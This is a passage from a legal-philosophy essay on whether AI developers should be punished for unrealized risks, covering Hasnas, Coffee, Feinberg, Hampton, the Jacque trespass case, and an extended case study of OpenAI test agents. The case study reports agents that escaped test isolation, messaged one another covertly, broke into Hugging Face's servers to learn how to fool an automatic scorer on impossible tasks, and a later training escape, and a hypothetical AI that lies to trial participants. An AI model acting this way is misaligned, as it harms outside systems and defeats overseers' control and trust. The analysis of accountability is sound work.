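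Hasnas thinks that what matters is how people use the idea of corporate blame, and that both sides have been asking the wrong question. He concludes that blaming a company is ethically acceptable only when it has no practical significance. Newspapers may say that Birch behaved disgracefully, but a court that uses Birch's blame to justify taking $2 billion makes people who did nothing disgraceful pay.

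Alschuler (2009), in *Two ways to think about the punishment of corporations*, compares corporate punishment to two old English practices. One was deodand, in which the Crown took any animal or object that had caused a death, such as a cart that had thrown its driver under a wagon. Buiter and Sibert (2020), in *Why Punish Corporations for Employees' Crimes*, describe a coroner who ordered a well destroyed after a man drowned in it in 1397. The other practice was frankpledge, which bound ten men together and fined all of them if someone from any of their households committed a crime and escaped.

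Alschuler thinks that people who blame a company as such are treating it like the well. He finds frankpledge wrong too, but less ridiculous, because it gives people a reason to watch one another. He argues that if this is the purpose of punishing companies, a company with a proper system for monitoring its staff should have a defence. In near-miss cases, this defence would spare a developer that took every precaution, while Weil would charge that developer in full.

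The ten men could watch one another, and so can Birch's engineers. But a pension fund that owns 1% of Birch can't inspect its safety tests, and the hospitals that use its systems know even less. *Crime and the corporation*, a reply to Alschuler, accepts group liability to an extent, provided the law imposes it through non-criminal sanctions. Weil's award is a non-criminal sanction because it comes from a civil court, but the same people pay whichever kind of court orders it.

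### Who pays the penalty

Even people who want punishment only to deter face a limit on penalties, because a court can't collect more than a company owns. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". He gave the example of a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection. Deterring the crime would take a fine of $12.5 million, more than the company is worth. He thought the trap especially affected safety violations, since they are easy to hide and staff can persuade themselves that they made a judgment call.

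Below that ceiling, a penalty large enough to deter passes through the company to people who are relatively blameless, an effect Coffee called "overspill". Birch's shareholders would bear a $2 billion award. A $20 billion award might force Birch to lay off staff or close services that patients rely on.

Coffee considered an "equity fine", which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. If Birch gave a public fund new shares amounting to a fifth of the total, the existing owners' holdings would fall from $100 billion to $80 billion, while Birch kept the cash it needs for wages and safety testing. This would protect technicians and patients better than a cash award, though staff who hold shares would still lose. The fund would also hold a $20 billion stake in Birch's commercial success, which is awkward for a body that is supposed to make AI safer.

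Shareholders who accepted a risk can't complain when they lose money, but that doesn't show they deserve punishment. Defenders of corporate punishment can argue that shareholders bought in hoping to profit from the same releases that endangered everyone else, and that limited liability means they can lose only what they put in. Some were also explicitly warned, as Anthropic's investors were. But someone who loses a bet has no grievance either, and he hasn't been punished for betting. The argument also doesn't cover a laid-off technician or a patient who used Birch's products, since neither was betting on Birch.

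Another defence distinguishes punishing someone from burdening them. When a judge sends a thief to prison, the thief's children suffer, but the judge isn't punishing them. Buiter and Sibert reply that the children's suffering is accidental, whereas a company can't bear a punishment itself, so the law makes its stockholders and employees suffer by design. Who is right depends on whether Birch is an agent. If it is, the award punishes Birch and only burdens its owners, but otherwise the award can only punish people.

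Even List's theory gives retributivists limited help. If Birch has no conscious experience, it can be to blame but can't suffer, so retributivists who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer can still make only people suffer. Retributivists who see punishment as a loss of freedom are easier to satisfy, because a court can take away a company's permission to do something. List mentions operating restrictions and bans as corporate punishments.

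The overspill objection is stronger for unrealized risk than for ordinary accidents. When the court awards $10 million in compensation, a pension fund that owns 1% of Birch loses $100,000. Its pensioners did nothing wrong, but neither did the participants, and someone has to bear the loss. When the court adds $2 billion, the fund loses another $20 million, but the participants suffered no corresponding loss. Since this additional $20 million doesn't compensate anyone, a defender has to justify taking it entirely by the harm the punishment prevents.

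This objection does not apply to part of the award. If Birch earned $300 million from a release that it should never have made, its owners had no right to that money, and a court that takes it back leaves them where they would have been without the release. A defender of the award then needs to justify only the remaining $1.7 billion.

### Reforming the company

Some sanctions harm bystanders much less. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the point of punishing a company is to reform its character (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Few now accept this old idea as an account of why we punish people, but the post asks what else anyone could want from punishing "these fictional people". On this view, a company's character is something like its lasting policies, incentives and habits, which a court can order it to change.

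A court might forbid Birch from paying bonuses that depend on release dates, require that its board see any report of a risk above a set level, and give its head of safety the power to delay a release. The judge could order all this without deciding whether Birch has a mind or multiplying 0.2% by $1 trillion. These measures would cost shareholders a small fraction of $2 billion and would bring some benefit to the people at risk.

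Reform alone deters poorly, though. Suppose the changes would cost Birch $100 million and a court would order them after one risky release in ten. Birch would expect to pay $10 million, so skipping the $50 million test would still be cheaper. Retributivists will also object that someone did something wrong in 2026 and that better procedures in 2030 do not address that wrong.

### Punishing the people who decided

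Those who think only people can act, not companies, can still support punishing executives. This avoids Coffee's trap, because the threat of prison does not depend on what the company owns. List's view also allows it. He says a person can be responsible for what a group does if they knowingly and voluntarily took on one of three kinds of role: carrying out the decision, authorizing it, or designing the organization that made it. At Birch, these might be the manager who deployed the system, the directors who approved it, and a founder who set up the company so that nobody could block a release.

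Prosecutors may find it easiest to charge whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that prosecutors found no basis for charging the corporation and instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had some basis, since the driver had failed to watch the road, but the driver hadn't designed the car or decided to make one person its last safeguard.

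American law can also punish senior executives personally. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. His authority to prevent or correct the problem was enough to convict him. His fine was $250. A retributivist might accept a $250 fine on those terms but not a prison sentence, so a law that threatened AI executives with prison should require proof that they knew about the danger and disregarded it. It should also stop companies from paying their executives' fines, because otherwise the burden will fall back on the shareholders.

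Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue both the company and the individuals, partly because the same evidence can be used against both and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others. Alschuler thinks these incentives are dangerous. Officers seeking leniency for themselves have had their companies plead guilty, and prosecutors have more recently pressed companies to gather information about their employees. In an AI case, an executive could seek leniency by blaming the tester who wrote the 0.2% report. A court should be wary of this, since the tester is one of the few people at Birch who did the job properly.

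### When an AI system carried out the conduct

Corporate criminal law usually finds a guilty employee and attributes that person's state of mind to the company. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this method fails for autonomous AI systems, because the system that causes the harm has no guilty mind in law, and its independence makes the people behind it harder to identify. Birch's system deceived the participants although no employee told it to.

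One proposal is for courts to study an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people who built and used it. Courts would use the way the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. They would then map how developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another, and divide responsibility among the people and companies involved.

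The safety design is good evidence of how much care Birch took. Birch may, for example, have rewarded its system for recruiting participants and given it no reason to avoid lying. I find the other two proxies less convincing as grounds for punishment. The system may have predicted that participants would believe its lies, but that doesn't show that anyone at Birch did. A court that treated the system's foresight as Birch's could be punishing Birch for knowledge that no one there had.

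This matters less than it might seem for a near-miss award, because people decided to deploy the system despite the report, and that decision is what would justify the $2 billion. The system's behavior shows only how dangerous their choice was.

The case is harder when AI systems also take part in the company's decision. Suppose one AI system ran Birch's safety tests, a second summarized them and left out the 0.2%, and a manager approved the summary. A 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, considered whether AI systems can be members of a group agent and how this affects the group's responsibility. Its agenda lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox called "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" On List's conditions, Birch could probably have got the information, because the test results were in its own files and someone could have read them.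 This makes it blameworthy for not checking, which is negligence rather than recklessness.

A company might instead agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever its AI systems do. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, a comment on List's work, argues that such agreements fill a responsibility gap only by relying on norms of group responsibility that need independent justification. An agreement would settle who compensates the trial participants, but it could not make Birch deserve punishment if companies never deserve it.

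### When the company has changed hands

A court may not reach a verdict until 2030 on a system that Birch deployed in 2026. By then Birch may have sold shares to the public and replaced its chief executive, and a new investor may control the board.

If French and List are right, Birch can still deserve punishment, because it remains the same agent as long as its way of making decisions survives, even if the people change. A person likewise remains to blame after the cells in his body have changed. But if the new owners have also replaced the approval rules and given the safety team a veto, Birch has kept little besides its name and bank account from the time it ignored the report. A court that follows Diamantis would then have nothing left to reform. Anyone who thinks that only people act would conclude that the guilty have left and the award falls on their successors.

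How unfair this is to the new shareholders depends on what they knew. Suppose Birch publicly disclosed the danger before they bought, and investors put the chance of a $2 billion award at one in ten. The company would be worth $200 million less, so the buyers would have paid about 0.2% less for their shares and could hardly complain when the award came. If Birch kept the report secret, the buyers paid too much, the founders who sold to them kept the difference, and the $2 billion would fall on people Birch had misled.

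If a change of ownership cancelled every penalty, a developer could escape punishment by selling itself after a near miss. Birch should still owe the participants their $10 million, since their claim doesn't depend on who owns the company now. But a judge deciding on punishment in 2030 would do better to pursue the executives who ignored the report, and recover their bonuses and share profits, than to penalize shareholders who bought later without knowing about the report.

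## Condemning recklessness without a large award

A judge who refuses the $2 billion award may still think that Birch behaved disgracefully and that someone in authority should say so. If the court only orders Birch to pay the participants $10 million for their medical bills, people could reasonably conclude that the law allows a company to ignore a report of a 0.2% risk of catastrophe.

### Punishment as condemnation

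In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg asked how a punishment differs from a mere penalty. A driver with a parking ticket and a thief in prison have both lost something because they broke a rule, but Feinberg argued that society uses the prison sentence to express resentment and disapproval. *Punishment as Language* explains that a punishment and its message usually come together in practice, because the authorities condemn the thief by treating him harshly.

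Feinberg thought this kind of condemnation could achieve several things. If a pilot shoots down a foreign airliner without orders, his government can disown the act by punishing him. A state that never punishes husbands who kill their wives' lovers seems to approve of the killings. When several people are under suspicion, punishing the guilty one clears the others. A court that publicly found Birch reckless would show that the law does not accept what Birch did and distinguish Birch from any competitor that paid for the $50 million test.

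His account is a problem for Weil's wish to drop the requirement of fault. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Feinberg used it to explain why people accept fines, but not imprisonment, without proof of fault: prison condemns the offender, and it is unfair to condemn someone who did nothing blameworthy. If punitive damages also condemn, a court that awards them against a developer that took every reasonable precaution falsely tells the public that the developer did something blameworthy.

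Jean Hampton, another American philosopher, tried to explain why a wrong calls for this response. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), which she wrote with Jeffrie Murphy, she argued that a wrongdoer acts as though he stood above his victim and could use her for his own purposes. In her view, punishment brings him down and so denies that he was ever above her.

Birch saved $50 million by leaving everyone else exposed to a danger it knew about. On Hampton's view, it treated their lives as less important than its own costs when it deployed the system, before anyone knew how things would turn out. If a company can be blamed at all, this is a good answer to Birch's complaint that nothing happened. The argument applies equally to Cedar, which hurt nobody. A developer that misread its test results in good faith did not put itself above anyone, so Hampton's argument gives no reason to punish it.

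### Condemnation in private lawsuits

Feinberg and Hampton were mainly writing about crime. Marc Galanter and David Luban applied Hampton's idea to punitive damages in "Poetic Justice" (1993), describing such an award as the victim's public defeat of the wrongdoer. Luban restated their position in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages* (1998), arguing that punitive damages are a punishment whose retributive aims matter as much as deterrence.

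Luban was replying to the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wanted to abolish punitive damages because he thought they did not deter. Viscusi responded in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998), complaining that his critics still had no evidence that the awards did any good. Luban could say that condemning a serious wrong is worthwhile even if nobody behaves better afterwards. Weil cannot, because his case for the $2 billion depends on its making developers more careful.

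Scott Hershovitz's *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs* (2017) extends the idea to tort law as a whole. It begins with *Alcorn v. Mitchell* (1872). Alcorn, a wealthy man, had just lost a lawsuit against Mitchell, who was much poorer, and he spat in Mitchell's face as the court adjourned. The crowd urged Mitchell to kill him, but Mitchell sued instead. The jury awarded $2,000, which the trial judge cut to $1,000, worth more than $250,000 today measured against average output per person. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the award, reasoning that people who could not get substantial damages for such insults would turn to violence.

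Mitchell had no medical bills, so the money did not repair anything. Hershovitz thinks it restored Mitchell's standing. If nobody responds to a wrong, people may come to think that the victim can be treated that way, and the jury rejected that idea by awarding Mitchell the money.

Hershovitz argues that ordinary compensation can have a similar effect. In another of his cases, a Sears employee backed up a van without looking and crushed Rosa Kresin. The jury awarded her $16.5 million in compensation and no punitive damages. Hershovitz thinks the jury was right not to condemn a careless driver as it might a malicious one, but that the award still made clear that the driver was responsible for her injuries. By the same reasoning, the $10 million shows that Birch had to look out for the trial participants, but it does not address the danger to anyone else.

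### A trespass that did no damage

A Wisconsin case gives the best support for condemning a wrong that causes no loss. According to FindLaw's *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, Steenberg had to deliver a mobile home in February 1994 to a neighbor of Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple. The private road to the site had a sharp bend and was under up to seven feet of snow, and the easiest route crossed the Jacques' field. The Jacques refused several times to let the company cross. Two employees later testified that an assistant manager told them to get the home in any way they could, so they plowed a path through the snow in the field and hauled the home across.

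The field was undamaged. The sheriff's office fined the manager $30. When the Jacques sued, the jury awarded them $1 in nominal damages, which courts grant for a violated right when there is no measurable loss, and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge threw out the $100,000 because Wisconsin did not allow punitive damages without compensatory ones. The rationale was that society has little interest in deterring unlawful but harmless conduct, which is much the same as Birch's objection.

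In 1997 the Wisconsin Supreme Court made an exception for deliberate trespass and restored the award. It borrowed an example from an 1814 English case, in which a man walks up and down outside a gentleman's window, stares in at him while he dines, and offers him a halfpenny for the damage. The Wisconsin judges thought a right to keep people off one's land meant little if anyone could violate it by paying a halfpenny, or $31.

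The case is a limited precedent for Birch. Steenberg's staff meant to cross the field, but nobody at Birch meant to cause a catastrophe. The court also said that every trespass does "actual harm", even when nobody can measure it in money. That harm seems to be only the violation of the owners' right, so the judges were arguably punishing a wrong rather than a harm. Even so, the Jacques sued over a violation of their own right, whereas the trial participants would be claiming for a danger to other people.

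The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), holding that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people who are not in court, though it may consider the danger to them when judging how reprehensible the defendant was. Colby (2008), in *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams*, calls this the end of "total harm" punitive damages. Birch's jury would therefore face much the same limit that Colby argued for in 2003.

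### How large the award has to be

The *Jacque* court justified the size of the award because Steenberg's conduct was brazen and because the penalty had to exceed the company's gain from the trespass to deter it from doing the same again. The judges refused to use a formula, but they admitted that a ratio of 100,000 to 1 could not stand if the $1 really measured the harm. Their reasoning did not require an estimate of the worst thing that could have happened in the field.

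People judge how severe an award is by comparing it with other awards, so condemnation does not correspond to a particular sum. If punitive damages against technology companies usually came to $1 million, $20 million would be a harsh rebuke. In a later case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cut a $1 million punitive award to $210,000, mainly because it was so large relative to the compensation, according to Foley & Lardner's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Exercises Discretionary Reversal Power to Reduce Punitive Damages Award*.

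An expressive theory could still produce a very large award against a rich company. Witnesses put Alcorn's wealth at between $50,000 and $200,000, so the $1,000 award was 0.5% to 2% of it. The same share of a company worth $100 billion is $500 million to $2 billion. The top figure matches Weil's only by coincidence. A company worth $1 billion that took the same risk would owe at most $20 million by this method, but $2 billion by Weil's. Neither Feinberg's nor Hampton's account supports Weil's calculation, which multiplies 0.2% by $1 trillion.

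### Why words might not be enough

A judge could condemn Birch in a strongly worded judgment without making it pay anything extra. Feinberg himself imagined a society that condemned criminals in a solemn public ritual, with music and drama, instead of making them suffer. Hershovitz replies that we judge whether people mean what they say by what they are willing to do. A parent who says she loves her child but will not give anything up for him is hard to believe. The sheriff's office could have fined Steenberg's manager up to $1,000 but chose $30, so the Jacques had good reason to think the office did not take the trespass seriously.

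This shows that condemnation usually has to burden the wrongdoer, but not that the burden must be painful for its own sake or must be money. A six-month delay to Birch's next release would also show that the court was serious. Encarnacion, in *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages*, gives a separate reason for preferring money paid to the victim. He thinks the right response to a serious wrong is for the victim to come out of it better off in some way, and that punitive damages let victims make the wrongdoer pay for this. That reason does not extend to strangers who were only put in danger.

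Companies may treat a small award as a business expense. If Birch saved $50 million by skipping the test and then paid $1 million for its recklessness, it came out $49 million ahead, and its competitors will notice. Following *Jacque*, the award should at least exceed what Birch gained. If the release earned Birch $300 million, a court could award slightly more than that, still far below $2 billion.

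Hershovitz's view may require a larger award. He suggests that a court may not convince people that they have a right unless it is willing to punish violations severely enough to deter them. If only one dangerous release in ten leads to a penalty, deterring Birch would take ten times its gain, or $3 billion. A defender of very large awards could use this argument, although it does not depend on the cost of the catastrophe. But the *Jacque* court did not multiply its award to account for trespassers who are never caught, and few people would say that it failed to vindicate the Jacques' right. The extra $2.7 billion therefore seems to rest on the deterrence argument and share its difficulties.

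### Four ways to condemn a developer

A legislature or court that wants to condemn Birch has several options besides a very large award. They differ in what they express and in who is likely to hear it.

| Response | Who speaks | What it expresses | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of recklessness with modest damages | Judge or jury | Birch knew about the danger and ignored it | The participants, other courts and investors |
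| Public inquiry | Elected representatives or a commissioner | Birch has to answer to the public it endangered | Everyone at risk |
| Published incident report | An investigator, or Birch itself | What went wrong and why | Regulators, engineers and competitors |
| Compelled change of practice | A court or regulator | Birch may not go on like this | Birch and the people still exposed |

A court's finding of recklessness is the clearest condemnation because the court makes it after hearing both sides. If the damages are modest, the participants also get almost no windfall. But such a finding requires a trial, and Zipursky, reviewing Hershovitz's article for Jotwell, objects that most tort cases settle, often confidentially, before a judge or jury decides whether the defendant did wrong. If Birch settles confidentially with the participants, nobody else will hear that it was reckless.

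An inquiry does not need a claimant, so it could examine Cedar as well as Birch and consider the danger to the whole public without treating the claim as belonging to 100 people. Its members may have political reasons to be harsh or lenient, and its conclusions deserve less trust than a verdict unless it tests the evidence carefully.

An incident report can embarrass a company just by stating the facts. It is more useful for safety if it avoids blame, because engineers will speak more freely to an investigator who is not looking for a culprit. A blame-free report does little to condemn anyone, so a legislature that wants both candor and condemnation should have one group investigate and another condemn.

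Ordering a company to change its practices is the most direct way to protect the people at risk. It can also be a costly rebuke if the company has to stop work until it complies. But a court can issue such an order without finding fault, and the public may then see it as routine, so the order should state what the company did wrong.

### The Australian hearing

Australia has publicly censured an AI developer without imposing a penalty. On 6 October 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and began by apologizing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, an unreleased OpenAI model had on 18 June accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September,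 when it wrote to a publicly listed email address. The company said the model had not reached any personal health records. Kwon told the committee, "Our response here was not good enough."

The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law.

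The breach resembles the trespass on the Jacques' field in that OpenAI's model went where it had no permission to go and did little measurable damage. But Steenberg's manager ordered the trespass, whereas Kwon described the breach as accidental. People at OpenAI did choose to wait weeks before telling anyone. Kwon said they had wanted to understand the facts first, but he called the delay "not good enough." He also said the breach should not have happened, but that is much weaker than admitting that OpenAI had recklessly tested a model it knew to be dangerous.

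By Hershovitz's standard, the apology should count for more if OpenAI gave something up to back it. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate, on reviewing possible incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. These are real changes, but little of the credit for them belongs to the hearing. OpenAI had announced the review the week before, after the attack on Hugging Face, and was also facing lawsuits and possible new laws.

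The hearing also shows how a company can soften its own censure. Sam Altman declined to appear, and The Straits Times noted that he would have attracted far more coverage than Kwon. But Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, and an uncomfortable hearing gives a company much less reason to hide its next breach than a $2 billion award would.

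Repeated censure may lose its force. In late 2024 an earlier Australian committee criticized OpenAI, Meta and Google for, among other things, their "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. It could only recommend stricter rules. That committee was mostly concerned with transparency, copyright and jobs, so the later breach does not prove that OpenAI had dismissed its criticism. But OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, and if each incident led to a hearing and an apology, few people would remember the later ones.

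Feinberg distinguished punishments, which express condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. On that model, a regulator could charge fixed fines for late reports and missed paperwork without condemning anyone. Courts and inquiries could then keep the word "reckless" for developers that knew about a serious danger and ignored it. If the same developer ignored such a danger again, a second reprimand would mean little, and the court should stop its releases until outsiders had tested the system.

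## Applying the steps to the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. An agent is an AI model that can carry out a task on a computer by itself. The attack did limited harm but might have done much more, so it raises nearly all the same questions as the invented clinical trial.

### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment and switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

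*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task.

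According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the internet, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get further in. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

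Early accounts said the agents were looking for the test answers. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They did not investigate the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own inquiry, so most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew beforehand comes from OpenAI.

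Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. It stopped the test, shut down the models mainly responsible and tightened the isolation of its research systems.

### Who has acted against OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that he did not want to sue. He said his company, which has about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with a large AI developer. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for better defenses against such attacks, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). The two companies were still talking in early August.

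Public officials have been less forgiving. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. A public interest law group sued on 29 September, and OpenAI said the suit had no merit. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware's justice department has since served a subpoena.

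California sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a danger or disturbance affecting a whole community. The state wants civil penalties, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

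### The worse outcome and its price

Many organizations download models and data from Hugging Face, so the worse outcome might have been an attack that spread to them. Agents with the same skills might also have attacked a hospital network or a power grid. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* warns that anything relying on a computer system or an internet connection "could be at risk in a future loss-of-control event". One of the three investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

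These warnings don't include probabilities, and Weil's method needs one. Suppose, for illustration, that the worse outcome would have cost $100 billion. The expected loss was then $10 million if the chance of that outcome was 0.01%, and $1 billion if it was 1%.

### The ten decisions

In what follows, the objector opposes charging OpenAI for the larger danger, and the defender supports it.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so Hugging Face has a complaint even if it lost little. It is less clear whether OpenAI wronged anyone else. The objector would say that nobody else lost anything, and that even a danger valued at $1 billion comes to 12.5 cents per person on Earth. The defender would answer that OpenAI exposed the public to a danger that people could neither know about nor refuse. To decide between them, a court needs to know what the agents could have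 done with their access. If they could not have altered anything that other organizations download, this attack put few outsiders at risk.

Hugging Face is the natural claimant, but it does not want to sue. The objector would say that a victim may drop its own claim, and under Weil's scheme there would then be no award at all. The defender would say that 200 employees should not decide for everyone else whether OpenAI answers for the danger, and that the attorney general can act for the public. The defender has the better argument here, since the objections from private law don't apply to a public authority. Delangue has asked for computing power that would protect other companies too, so his request resembles Weil's safety fund. We still need to know what the two companies have agreed, particularly whether Hugging Face promised to keep anything confidential.

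A $10 million penalty would probably change little, since it is only a tenth of the value of the computing power that Delangue asked OpenAI to provide. The objector would add that a $1 billion penalty might discourage companies from investigating at all. But the defender can reply that the cost of the July attack evidently did not lead OpenAI to fix everything. According to California, another agent escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, yet the run continued for two more hours.

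To set a deterrent penalty, a court would also need to know how often such failures come to light. California says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators of more than 80. If only publicly reported incidents could lead to a penalty, the penalty would have to be at least three times the expected loss, or $30 million or $3 billion. This is only a rough guide because the incidents vary in seriousness.

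OpenAI's own report contains the best evidence of fault. In late May, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in an internal software service, and around the same time an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. It took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began the activity that led to the attack, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

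The objector would say that OpenAI repaired what it found and could not have foreseen the new flaw. The defender would reply that OpenAI didn't need to foresee it, because it already knew that its agents looked for ways out. OpenAI later ran one of its ordinary review systems on records of the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A version that only alerted staff would probably not have spoiled the test. The known facts look like negligence at least. To find recklessness, a court would need to know who approved the restart on 7 July and what they had read. Even if they ignored the risk of a break-in, that would not show that they ignored the risk of a $100 billion loss.

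OpenAI had plenty of notice that breaking into other people's computers is illegal. It had also signed a binding agreement with California in 2025 that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The defender could argue that this makes OpenAI's position much worse than BMW's, but the objector would be right that neither the ban on hacking nor a promise to have a committee gives a company notice that it may owe $1 billion for a disaster that never happened. The agreement could change that if its terms covered internal tests and set out penalties.

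Luck is harder to assess. The objector would say the harm was limited because the agents were only trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The defender would reply that OpenAI did not choose or enforce that limit. Wijk and colleagues report that activity fell sharply from 12 July, mainly because many agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it was over.

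More testing could help settle this. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. Investigators could run the same models many times in a replica of the original environment, including on tasks where causing damage would help them succeed. If the models still did little damage, the objector would have good evidence that the outcome was not just luck.

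The existing law gives a much wider range of penalties than one might expect. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI companies. The total depends on what counts as a violation:

| What the court counts | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Actions Hugging Face reconstructed | 17,600 | $88 million |

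These are illustrations, since no court has decided how to count. The objector would say that $1 billion is far outside the range, because it would take 200,000 violations. The defender could accept the lower charge of $10 million, which falls inside the range. Taking OpenAI's profits would add little if the court looked only at the test, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The money OpenAI saved by not monitoring the test properly would be a better measure of its gain, but that figure is missing.

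OpenAI told CBS News that California is singling it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The objector would stress that other developers' models have also entered outside systems. The defender would say that a state has a good reason to begin with an attack by 700 agents, and that other companies' failures don't excuse restarting a test two days after discovering a serious breach. OpenAI's complaint would be much stronger if its competitors had ignored similar warnings and California had left them alone. A court would need the competitors' internal records to learn whether they had ignored such warnings.

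Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal OpenAI team had seen some of this, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July. The objector would say that no single person consciously disregarded the danger, so shareholders would pay for a decision that nobody made. The defender would blame the company for failing to get warnings to the people who could act on them. Neither should treat the agents' recorded reasoning as OpenAI's own state of mind. Both should ask whether the people who saw the warnings had a way to stop the test. The staff on call on 27 June apparently had some say, so their advice is important evidence.

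The objector could support every form of censure California wants except a charge for the larger danger. A court order can require OpenAI to isolate its tests better and let outsiders check them. The defender would object that OpenAI already promises to do most of this, so an order might express little censure and impose little burden. The order would matter more if the court also published what went wrong and stopped further high-risk tests until outsiders had confirmed that the new controls worked. It is unknown whether they do, and the September escape is a reason for doubt.

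### Judgment on the known facts

If California proves the facts in OpenAI's own report, a judge should find that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, order outside testing of its controls before further tests of this kind, and impose the ordinary civil penalties. Hugging Face should be able to recover its losses if it changes its mind. The judge should refuse both the $10 million and the $1 billion charges, because nobody announced them in advance and the probability they are based on is invented.

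If documents showed that whoever approved the restart knew agents had repeatedly escaped onto the internet, the judge should say that OpenAI was reckless about breaking into other companies' systems. In a suit by Hugging Face, that could justify ordinary punitive damages, but it would not support a charge for a $100 billion loss unless someone at OpenAI had been aware of a danger on that scale.

### If OpenAI had disclosed nothing

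OpenAI might not have been able to keep the attack secret for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of one of OpenAI's internal systems when OpenAI contacted them on 20 July. California and OpenAI also disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves. The state says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, while OpenAI's report says the company found the first evidence itself.

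If OpenAI had realized on 20 July what its agents had done and kept quiet, though, the case for punishment would be much stronger. A decision to hide a break-in from its victim couldn't be excused as carelessness, and a company doesn't need a new statute to know that it is wrong. Hugging Face would probably have been less willing to forgive. OpenAI would also have a much weaker complaint about being singled out, since it could no longer say that it was being punished for its honesty.

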